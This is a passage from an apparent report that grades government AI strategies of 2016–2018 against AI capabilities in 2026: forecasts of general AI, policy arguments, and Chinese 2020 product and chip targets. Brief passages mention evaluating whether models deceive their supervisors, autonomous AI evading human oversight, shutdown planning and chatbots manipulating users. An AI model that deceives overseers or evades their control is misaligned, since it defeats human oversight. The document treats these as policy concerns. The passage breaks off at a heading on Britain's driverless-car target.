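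Developers achieved natural communication and more general ability by enlarging the learning systems of the second wave, not through the explanatory models that had been predicted. There is still no clear account of how those systems work. A model can write out its reasoning, but the steps are sometimes irrelevant or repetitive, and a wrong answer may be as fluent and confident as a right one. The predicted abilities did arrive, but the prediction that explanatory models would produce them was a miss. The fairest label for it is "too early", since such models may still be developed.

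DARPA backed this belief with funding. The 2019 update of the plan records that the agency had announced a multiyear campaign, "AI Next", whose aims included explainable systems and common-sense reasoning. When the government asked for comments for the update, nearly 50 people and organisations responded, and none asked it to remove any of the seven research priorities. The National Science and Technology Council kept the 2016 wording of those priorities and added boxes of new material, but left out the vision of future uses and the passage on waves. In the new material, it described recent progress as mainly machine learning applied to "well-defined tasks", such as classifying genetic sequences, managing radio spectrum and grading cancers. It still used "general-purpose AI" to mean something with the full versatility of a person.

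### China's longer list

China's State Council organised its plan of July 2017 around five kinds of intelligence, listed in DigiChina's translation:

- Big-data intelligence draws knowledge and decisions from very large collections of data.
- Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and other signals.
- Swarm intelligence pools the efforts of huge numbers of people over the internet.
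- Hybrid intelligence keeps a person involved in what the machine does.
- Autonomous intelligence runs vehicles, ships and robots without an operator.

The State Council wanted "important progress" in all five by 2020, but gave no measure of it, so nobody can score that goal. For 2030, it wanted "major breakthroughs" in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Big-data and cross-media intelligence are not on the later list, although they are the closest of the five to the models that came to dominate, which learn from vast collections of text and often handle images and sound as well. (The list ends with "and other areas", so their absence may mean little.)

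Some later passages in the plan look prescient in 2026. The State Council called for language technology, including automated generation, that would work across many styles, languages and subjects. It also wanted research on "digital creation" centred on visual media, learning from small samples, platforms to automate software development, and computing clusters for large-scale training. Nothing in the American plan of the previous year comes as close to describing image generation.

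The plan's mention of generation is better described as part of a broad list than as a forecast. Its three boxes on research and platforms have 21 headings, including quantum AI, brain-inspired chips and virtual reality. A government that names almost every active field of research will name the successful ones, but doing so does not help its laboratories decide where to focus. The State Council did give some priority to language understanding and unsupervised learning, and those were good choices that count as successful forecasts.

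### Recognition, translation and sectors

Most other governments thought of AI mainly as something that recognises, sorts or converts. Britain's 2017 Industrial Strategy defined AI with three examples: visual perception, speech recognition and translation between languages. The House of Lords committee adopted this definition the following year. Germany's federal strategy aimed at "weak" AI, meaning systems for specific problems, and divided it into automated deduction, expert systems, pattern recognition, robotics and human-machine interaction. Automated deduction includes proof by machine, an old field that was unfashionable in 2018 but has since become important.

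The Villani mission's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a short explainer that accompanied the national report but is not part of the core set, states the French view especially clearly. It says that existing programs can each do only "one single and delimited task". A program trained to tell cats from dogs, for instance, will call a human face a cat or a dog "without flinching". The explainer suggests that anyone who doubts that machines are still far from matching people should talk briefly with the most advanced chatbot. That was a fair test in March 2018 but stopped working within five years. As an assumption about later systems, the single-task limit was wrong. Like its American counterpart, it implied that broader abilities would arrive later than they did.

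The mission did better on labelled data, which it called "very expensive to produce". It put unsupervised learning at the centre of current research because success would make AI less dependent on such data, as later happened. But the use it gave for the method was finding groups of people who behave alike. It described translation software as the product of millions of texts that humans had already translated. It also said that neural networks for language were usually recurrent, meaning that they read a sentence in order, although transformers had been introduced nine months earlier.

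In the explainer, the mission pointed out that translation was better between French and Spanish than between Danish and Romanian, because more translated documents existed for the first pair. General-purpose models still depend on how much text is available. Bengio and colleagues cite a test of 83 languages in which models did much worse on those with few digital resources, and a study in which models answered 79 percent of questions about everyday American culture correctly but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopian culture.

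Many governments wrote about AI by sector rather than by ability. France's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018) focuses on health, ecology, transport, and defence and security. India's think tank NITI Aayog chose health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport, according to Digital Watch's *Indian government think-tank releases discussion paper on national AI strategy*. DataGovHub's *Japan AI Strategy* lists Japan's chosen sectors as productivity, health and welfare, mobility, and information security. In the last of Japan's three phases, separate areas of use would merge into one system, meaning that industries would share data and services, not that one model would do many jobs.

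All three lists include health and transport. None includes writing or programming, which became two of the most common uses of general-purpose models, except as part of a category as broad as productivity. Listing sectors is a reasonable way to distribute public money, but it directs attention to where AI will be used and away from what it will be able to do. A ministry that asks hospitals and farms what they need, for example, is unlikely to hear about a system that writes.

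The governments were also reading one another's plans. A slide presentation by SPRi, a South Korean institute for software policy, listed the American, Chinese and Japanese plans alongside South Korea's own programme of December 2016, then summarised the seven American research priorities. Agreement among these documents is therefore weak evidence that each government reached the same view independently.

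At least two of the twenty core documents, the American research plan of 2016 and the Chinese plan of 2017, clearly discuss language generation, image generation or coding. This count excludes translation, which many of the documents mention. There may be others, since a passing mention is easy to miss in a 150-page report. Both plans mention generating text and making software, but only the Chinese plan mentions something close to generating images. Neither plan treats these abilities as parts of a single development.

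### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Progress has quickly outpaced even recent reviews. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems had a 50 percent success rate on software tasks that would take a person just over two hours, and an 80 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person 25 minutes. By December, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

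AI progressed even faster in mathematics. The same review describes gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and lists problems that need "novel insight" among those AI could not solve. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that answered a decades-old question, the invariant subspace problem, with a counterexample. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version. The American plan of 2016 listed several ways AI could help scientists but did not include proving theorems.

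The National Science and Technology Council expected AI to support decisions about medical diagnosis and treatment, and thought that people and AI together would do this best. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, tested a system that asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from a medical journal, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. AI can now diagnose simulated patients better than many doctors can, but the study had no group of doctors who used the AI, so it does not show whether doctors and AI together would do best. Bengio and colleagues add that a model's accuracy alone poorly predicts how well a person will do with its help.

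Vision is less reliable than these results might suggest, which is odd given that image recognition was the great success of the years before 2016. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The council wrote in 2016 that machines often struggled with scenes a child could take in easily. That is still partly true a decade later, and extra reasoning does little to fix it.

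Robots lag further behind. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed household work among the things AI could not usefully do. A robot could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, but it still failed when it met oddly shaped objects or unexpected events. Some later results are better. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, though a production line is far more predictable than a kitchen. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The method that worked for language has also had less data to learn from in robotics, because no collection of recorded hand movements compares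 with the text on the internet.

In their passages on robots, neither the American nor the Chinese plan states whether robots would arrive before machines that write, though the Chinese plan suggests they would. The State Council described industrial robots, service robots and driverless vehicles as "gradually entering practical application", and wanted industry to use smart robots on a large scale. It listed open-ended language generation among the technologies that still needed a breakthrough. The American council presented both robots and language generation as research problems. It acknowledged that robots needed to get better at handling varied objects and moving over rough ground, and asked for systems that could hold a real-time conversation, work out what the other person wanted, choose a suitable style and recover from misunderstandings. Modern chatbots fit this description well,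 but the council did not estimate when researchers might build them.

### The grades

An asterisk marks an assumption that a government made in describing the AI of its time.

| Government and date | Claim | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2016 | AI can summarise text from several sources | Hit | Widely available from 2022 |
| United States, 2016 | AI can translate speech live | Hit | Early products existed already; quality and range grew later |
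| United States, 2016 | AI tutors can be universally available | Partial hit | Chatbots can tutor, but access is very uneven |
| United States, 2016 | AI may formulate legal arguments | Hit | Possible by 2023, with invented citations |
| United States, 2016 | AI can help with hypotheses and software | Hit | Coding assistants from 2021; scientific uses followed |
| United States, 2016 | Narrow solutions do not generalise* | Miss, too late | Text prediction led to models for many tasks |
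| United States, 2016 | Image recognition needs human labels* | Partial hit | Captions replaced much labelling, but not all |
| United States, 2016 | A third wave may bring natural communication and more general ability | Hit | General-purpose models do both |
| United States, 2016 | Explanatory models may be the route to it | Miss, too early | Larger learning systems got there first |
| United States, 2016 | Scenes easy for a child are hard for machines* | Partial hit | Much improved, but vision still causes most errors on easy questions |
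| United States, 2016 | People and AI together diagnose best | Cannot be scored | The main comparison left out doctors using AI |
| China, 2017 | Important progress in five kinds of intelligence by 2020 | Cannot be scored | No measure of progress |
| China, 2017 | Unsupervised learning and language understanding are central problems | Hit | Both were central to large language models |
| China, 2017 | Breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence by 2030 | Not yet due | The period is still running |
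| France, 2018 (explainer) | Each program does one delimited task* | Miss, too late | The same model now does many |
| France, 2018 (explainer) | Unsupervised learning would reduce the need for labels | Hit | Pre-training uses unlabelled text |

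## What the strategies said about human-level AI

General-purpose models do far more than the strategies expected of narrow AI, but under a strict definition they are still not general AI. Anyone scoring the strategies therefore has to judge separately what governments wrote about machines that could match a person at every kind of mental work.

The White House took the clearest position. In its October 2016 survey, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It described this as the current consensus of "the private-sector expert community" and said its own Committee on Technology agreed. The covering letter similarly described general AI as "very unlikely" within 20 years.

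Other passages in the survey are less confident. In a footnote to the sentence about decades, expert opinion ranges from 2030 to "centuries from now". Later, the council describes a poll of AI researchers in which 80 percent thought human-level AI would come eventually and half thought there was at least an even chance of it by 2040.

### Firmer than the evidence

An even chance by 2040 means that the middle estimate was 24 years away, with a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. The council treated this kind of middle estimate as a minimum. Its footnote also conflicts with the word "consensus", because the range started at 2030, only 14 years away, and anyone at that end disagreed with "at least decades".

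The survey it cited was by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, who questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Drawing a straight line between the first two gives a rough figure for 2036, when the period in the White House letter ends:

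chance by 2036 ≈ 10 + 40 × (2036 − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) percent

Here *a* is the median year for a 10 percent chance and *b* the median year for a 50 percent chance.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Rough chance by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 31% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
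| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 31% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |

Every group's figure is above 20 percent, the top of the range that US intelligence agencies assign to "very unlikely". That cutoff is approximate, and being able to do most professions is not quite the same as matching a person across all cognitive tasks. But a reader would have to discount these answers heavily to arrive at "very unlikely".

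It was reasonable to discount Müller and Bostrom's survey somewhat. Only 31 percent of the people invited had replied, and the largest group had attended conferences for researchers committed to building general AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts 29 of the 170 respondents as leading experts. Müller and Bostrom themselves warned that people tend to predict human-level AI in about 25 years, no matter when they are asked. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a later survey gave a median of 45 years, or 120 years when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way. The council called the predictions it cited highly uncertain, but it did not explain why the uncertainty should favour a late date.

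Its footnote cites AI's long history of excessive optimism as one reason. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would win at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But not all early forecasts were optimistic. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, most expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more. The council also noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than coin flips. That record is a better reason to give a wide range of dates than to be confident that human-level AI won't arrive for 20 years.

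At least one prominent person in the private sector had already given an earlier date than any in the council's range. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 50 percent chance of general AI by 2028. DeepMind built AlphaGo, so his view was hardly marginal by 2016.

The council may have taken its consensus partly from the 161 responses to the White House's request for information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with long-term risks from AI, published extracts from them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of a large computing society, says that most experts think superhuman AI is decades away and may never come. Stephen Smith of the main American AI association describes most researchers as sceptical about superintelligence.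 If these responses were typical, the council fairly reported what the professional bodies had told it, though neither respondent speaks for the private sector.

### Would the right policy be the same either way?

The council also argued that the fears made little difference to what the government should do now. Its argument has four steps, the third of them unstated:

1. Suppose the fears about superintelligent AI are well founded. Then certain policies are right for the near to medium term.
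2. Suppose the fears are groundless. Then "almost exactly the same policies" are right.
3. A belief that would not change what the government does should not influence its policy.
4. So long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy".

The council wrote that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

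The conclusion follows if step 2 is true, and one expensive counterexample would be enough to damage step 2. Suppose a measure costs *c* and would cut the chance of a disaster by a fraction *r*. If the disaster has a probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, the measure is worth buying when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The measure can be worthwhile even if *p* is small, though it is a waste of money if the fears are groundless and *p* is zero. A $100 million measure that removed a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster would pay for itself once the probability of the disaster passed 0.1 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure these quantities well for AI.

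Incident reporting fits the council's argument well, better than some other measures that governments now debate. The council wanted the transport department to help companies share more safety data on automated vehicles and aircraft. A system that collects crash reports could also collect reports of software that failed to follow its instructions.

The case for evaluating frontier models, the most capable AI systems, depends partly on what people fear those models might do. Any buyer wants to know whether a product works, but testing whether a model would deceive its supervisors is worthwhile only if somebody thinks it might. lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI* reproduces a House of Lords debate in which one speaker pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements, and asked ministers to consider compelling companies to open their models to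 testing. It is hard to decide whether to compel companies without first deciding how seriously to take the fears.

The same goes for the security of model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. A company will guard its weights as a trade secret. But protecting them from a foreign intelligence service costs much more, and a government has little reason to require it unless a stolen model could do grave harm.

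Emergency planning is the clearest counterexample, because a government that thinks AI can't escape human control has no reason to decide in advance who may order a data centre to shut down. Others see a reason to prepare. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on possible future risks from autonomous AI that evades human oversight. In January 2026 a member of the Lords reminded ministers of a promise to consult and legislate on general AI and superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 22nd January 2026* (2026).

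A good deal of step 2 survives this test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of progress and forums for international coordination are worth having whether it comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it comes early. They also set out the costs of too much precaution, including compliance burdens that favour large companies and research that nobody ever starts. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text under human direction, but its classification of policies is an argument that readers can check for themselves.)

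So the council was roughly right about cheap, general preparation and wrong about expensive, specific preparation. It could overlook the expensive kind because it assumed there would be time later. President Obama stated that assumption in a *Wired* interview, which MIRI quotes. He favoured watching for benchmarks, and thought that if general AI was three or five decades off, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. That holds only if the warning gives governments enough time to hire experts, pass laws and build secure facilities. The argument that policy is the same either way therefore depends on the forecast.

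### Two replies from 2016

MIRI called the report "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI wanted officials to take long-term risk seriously, so it had some reason to be pleased that they discussed it at all, even in a passage that said it should not drive policy. Other respondents had wanted less attention paid to it. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the White House that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and school debating clubs.

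The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was much less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought AI should be compared to the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, whereas the council had written that many people compared its promise to the effects of mobile computing. He expected AI to put many people out of work in the near term and eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people. He suspected that officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, though he gave no evidence.

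Hibbard set no date for human-level AI, so his forecast is no easier to score than the council's. But he was right about a nearer-term development. He wrote that the richest technology companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people do, and he worried about how such machines might manipulate people who made them constant companions. He proposed a public right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, backed by a government effort to detect and analyse the powerful ones. The case for this policy, too, depends on how seriously the fears should be taken.

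### What other governments wrote

The House of Lords committee dealt with general AI in a few lines. *AI in the UK* defined it much as the White House had and reported "little to no progress" towards it, citing written evidence from one professor, Michael Wooldridge. It said that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI in the rest of the report, because narrow systems were likely to have the greatest impact on people's lives. Some witnesses complained that talk of superintelligence drew attention from immediate threats to remote ones. The committee was more careful than the White House about the history of AI, citing research by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy that found that some accounts exaggerate the early hype and that many computer scientists had made far more moderate predictions.

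In France, Villani and colleagues named "the myth of Singularity" and transhumanism in the introduction to their report as ideas behind new stories and fears about AI. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave people far behind. Villani and colleagues mainly worried that such ideas came from Silicon Valley and would lead Europe to accept a single, American vision of the technology. In the explainer published with the report, the Villani mission forecast that "strong AI", able to match people in all fields, was "highly unlikely anytime soon". In his foreword, Villani admitted that as a young mathematician in the 1990s he had "deeply underestimated" the impact of AI.

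The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) uses the same vocabulary, defining both "strong" and "weak" AI, but plans only for the weak kind. It makes no claim about when strong AI might arrive. The ministries partly protected themselves by promising to update the strategy at the beginning of 2020.

The goals in the Asian plans already described are not forecasts of human-level AI, though they are easy to confuse with general AI. It would be unfair to grade them as forecasts. China could achieve a breakthrough in any of the kinds of intelligence on its list for 2030 and still be far from a machine with the full range of human abilities. Japan's last phase was about connecting industries, and Singapore's strategy was built on five projects.

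### Where opinion stands in late 2026

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved much earlier since 2016, with few exceptions. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put the central estimate in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The survey took place before most of the progress in reasoning models and agents.

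AI companies give earlier dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats it as plausible that by 2030 a system will match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, said in June 2025 that general AI would begin to happen in 2030. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* warns that such dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. That is a fair reason to look for views from outside the companies, although some outsiders have also given early dates. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, still far earlier than most forecasts of a decade ago.

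The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

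The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. That is already the top of the range for "very unlikely", even though this event is more demanding than the one in the White House letter and the letter's period runs almost eight years longer. The letter therefore looks overconfident even by the estimates of a forecaster with comparatively late dates. It could still turn out to be right, as a median of 2047 would suggest.

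People still present this disagreement as a consensus. On 3 February 2026 Lord Ranger of Northwood told the House of Lords that "most experts" predicted general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). His dates are close to the median of the large survey, but half the answers fall on each side of a median, and the other methods were giving dates in the 2030s.

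### Grading the statements

Grading these statements requires fixed meanings for their vague words, so here "decades" means at least 20 years and "soon" means within five years. An asterisk marks an assumption about the state of AI or about what to plan for.

| Government and date | Statement | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2016 | Broadly human-like intelligence is very unlikely within 20 years | Not yet due | The period ends in October 2036 |
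| United States, 2016 | General AI will not arrive for at least decades | Not yet due | Same period, on the reading above |
| United States, 2016 | Expert dates range from 2030 to centuries away | Partial hit | A wide range did exist, but Legg had given even odds by 2028 |
| United States, 2016 | Half of surveyed researchers see at least even odds by 2040 (borrowed forecast) | Not yet due | The date is 2040 |
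| United States, 2016 | Near-term policy is almost the same whether or not the fears are justified | Cannot be scored | A judgment about what governments should do, which no event can settle |
| United Kingdom, 2018 (Lords) | There has been little to no progress towards general AI* | Cannot be scored | No agreed measure of progress |
| United Kingdom, 2018 (Lords) | Narrow AI is likely to have the greatest impact | Cannot be scored | No date, and general-purpose models fit neither category |
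| France, 2018 (explainer) | Strong AI is highly unlikely anytime soon | Hit | None by March 2023, though this was an easy claim |
| Germany, 2018 | Weak AI is the kind to plan for* | Cannot be scored | A choice of scope, with no forecast attached |

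## Technical targets with dates

Most of what governments wrote about human-level AI cannot be checked until 2036 or later, but the deadlines for two groups of nearer-term claims have passed. China's industry ministry set performance figures for AI products to reach by 2020, and the British government named 2021 as the year for cars without a human operator. Most of the Chinese figures are impossible to grade, although they look like the most testable statements in the core set. The British statement, which is much less specific, clearly failed.

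### China's product targets for 2020

Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, translated the action plan that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in December 2017. The ministry wanted Chinese speech recognition to be 96 percent accurate on average across "multi-scenarios", and more than 92 percent accurate when the speaker was five metres away. Researchers usually measure accuracy in Chinese by character. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one, add up the wrong characters (*S*), the missing ones (*D*) and the extra ones (*I*), and divide by the number of characters in the correct transcript (*N*):

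accuracy = 1 − (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*

A speech recognition system with 96 percent accuracy gets about one character in 25 wrong. Three Chinese companies, Baidu, Sogou and iFlytek, had each announced about 97 percent accuracy in November 2016, so by their own account they had passed the target a year before the ministry set it. Results on public tests were more mixed. The best published systems of 2020 got about 5 percent of characters wrong on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin sentences read aloud in quiet rooms. Standard systems got about 30 percent wrong on recordings of real Mandarin meetings, released in 2021, in which the microphones were on the table and people talked over one another.

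The average therefore depends on the mix of recordings, which the ministry did not specify. A system that is 98 percent accurate on dictation and 70 percent on meetings would average 96.6 percent if one recording in twenty is a meeting, and 92.4 percent if one in five is.

The ministry wanted software to detect more than 97 percent of faces in "complex dynamic scenes" and correctly recognise more than 90 percent. If the second figure applies only to detected faces, a system could meet both targets and still identify only about 87 percent of the people in view (0.97 × 0.90). The ministry also set no limit on false matches, which is a worse problem. Face recognition software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on a watchlist but also flags more strangers, so even a poor system can reach 90 percent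 if false matches are not limited.

Results from the period varied widely with the conditions. In 2018 the US standards agency NIST found that the best software failed in only 0.2 percent of searches through a database of 26.6 million portrait photographs. When London's police tried live face recognition on crowds in 2018 and 2019, using Japanese software, independent researchers could confirm only eight of the 42 matches they examined. Neither test measured how Chinese software performed on Chinese streets, which was the subject of the target.

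The translation target was more than 85 percent accuracy between Chinese and English, in both directions. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Bilingual raters gave its sentences about 69 points out of 100 and the professionals' sentences almost the same. Later that year, professional translators in another study preferred the human versions when they compared whole documents instead of single sentences. On the raters' 100-point scale, a professional translator would have missed the ministry's target. If accuracy instead means the share of sentences that convey roughly the right meaning, 85 percent could have been easy for news and hard for conversation.

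The target for medical imaging is unclear as written. In Triolo and Kania's translation, the most advanced Chinese system should detect more than 95 percent of common diseases of the brain, lung, eye, bone, heart and breast, with under 1 percent false negatives and under 5 percent false positives. The false negative rate is the share of sick people whose disease the system misses, so a rate below 1 percent already means detecting more than 99 percent of cases. That makes the 95 percent figure redundant, unless the ministry meant that the system should cover 95 percent of the diseases on its list.

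For comparison, Google researchers published a large study of breast screening in *Nature* in January 2020. In its British data, the AI caught about 65 percent of the cancers, and the first radiologist to read each scan caught about 63 percent. Those figures are low partly because the study counted cancers that doctors found up to three years later. The AI also raised a false alarm for about 6 percent of the women without cancer. Missing under 1 percent of cancers was far out of reach for both software and doctors on a test like that, but it might have been possible on scans that doctors had chosen because the disease was plain to see.

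Even a system that met the target could be awkward to use. If 50 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease, a system with 1 percent false negatives and 5 percent false positives would find nearly all 50 but also flag about 500 healthy people, so only about one in eleven of the people flagged would have the disease.

### Numbers without a test

The ministry set targets for these four products without naming a test set for any of them. There was probably no Chinese standard to name, because the same plan called for "standard test data sets" and a third-party testing platform by 2020.

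This left companies free to choose their own tests. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* describes a "national team" of companies building open platforms for AI, with iFlytek responsible for voice, Tencent for medical imaging and Baidu for autonomous vehicles. Companies in that position have a strong incentive to report whichever result looks best.

Independent tests existed for some of this work. In its face recognition tests, NIST, the American standards agency, keeps the photographs secret and runs the companies' software itself, so developers cannot tune their products to the test. Yitu, a Chinese company, won a prize for accuracy in a face recognition contest that NIST ran in 2017. The ministry may not have wanted an American agency to judge its work, but it could have copied the method.

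Some other figures in the plan avoid this problem because they are in physical units, which have an agreed meaning. The ministry wanted the camera mount on a consumer drone to be precise to 0.005 degrees by 2020. DJI, the largest Chinese maker, advertised that figure for its Mavic Air in January 2018, about six weeks after the date on the plan. The officials who set this three-year target were probably describing a product already in development.

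Apart from medical imaging, the accuracy targets also mostly required existing kinds of product to perform about as well as companies already claimed, or slightly better. So even if they are interpreted in a way that means China met them, they are weak evidence of foresight.

### The chip target

For data-centre chips, the ministry wanted 128 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) at 16-bit precision and more than 1 teraflops per watt. At 16-bit precision, a chip stores each number in 16 binary digits, which is accurate enough for most of the calculations in training a neural network.

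Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019. It gave the chip's speed as 256 TFLOPS at 16 bits, twice the target, and its maximum power as 310 watts:

256 ÷ 310 = 0.83 TFLOPS per watt

At that speed, the chip needed to draw less than 256 watts to meet the second half of the target, but its efficiency fell about 17 percent short. Chips from the American company Nvidia show roughly how demanding each half was.

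| Chip | Launched | TFLOPS at 16 bits | Maximum watts | TFLOPS per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 256 | 310 | 0.83 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |

The ministry's speed target was cautious, almost the same as the speed of the V100, the leading AI chip at the time. Its efficiency target was bolder, at more than twice the V100's efficiency, and the A100 did not reach it either.

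Scoring this target still requires some choices. The figures are manufacturers' peak figures, and chips run slower on real work. The ministry also did not state whether one chip had to meet both halves of the target, or whether the chip had to be made in China (a Taiwanese company manufactured the Ascend 910). But people who disagree on these points can each do the division and see exactly where they differ, which they could not do with the target of 85 percent accurate translation.

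For chips in phones, cameras and cars, the ministry again wanted more than 1 TFLOPS per watt. Huawei's smaller Ascend 310, from 2018, offered 8 TFLOPS at 8 watts, or exactly 1 TFLOPS per watt.

The ministry added that these smaller chips should support "mainstream" kinds of neural network, and gave three examples. A convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters over an image to find patterns wherever they occur. A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with extra controls over what it keeps and what it forgets. In both recurrent kinds, each step needs the result of the one before:

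*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the current item and *h*ₜ the summary so far. Because each summary depends on the one before, a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. Transformers compare all the items in a passage directly, so the chip can process the whole passage in parallel during training. Google researchers had introduced them in June 2017, six months before the plan. By 2020 transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language research and were starting to replace them in speech, while CNNs remained common for images.

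Naming the older networks did little harm, because the ministry gave them only as examples ("such as") and a chip that quickly multiplies large grids of numbers can also run a transformer. The list is better evidence of what officials considered normal in 2017 than of a planning mistake.

| Chinese target for 2020 | Test named? | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition 96% accurate, and above 92% at five metres | No | Cannot be scored | About 95% on read sentences, about 70% in meetings |
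| Face recognition above 90% in complex scenes | No | Cannot be scored | No limit on false matches |
| Chinese-English translation above 85% | No | Cannot be scored | The measure decides the result |
| Imaging with under 1% false negatives and under 5% false positives | No | Cannot be scored | Depends on which patients and how long doctors follow them |
| Drone camera mount precise to 0.005 degrees | Physical unit | Hit | DJI advertised it in January 2018 |
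| Data-centre chip of 128 TFLOPS | Physical unit | Hit | Ascend 910 reached 256 |
| Data-centre chip above 1 TFLOPS per watt | Physical unit | Partial hit | Ascend 910 reached 0.83 |
| Device chip above 1 TFLOPS per watt | Physical unit | Partial hit | Ascend 310 reached exactly 1 |

### What counts as a driverless car

Forecasts about driverless cars usually have a clear date but an unclear target, because politicians use "self-driving" for very different things. Engineers rely on SAE International, a professional association, for a scale that sorts vehicles by how much the person still has to do.

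| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain areas or conditions, and stops safely if it cannot go on | Nothing, within those limits |
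| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The largest difference for a passenger is between levels 3 and 4, because the driver's seat can be empty only at level 4 and above. Today's driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are at level 4. Nobody runs a level 5 service.

### Britain's 2021

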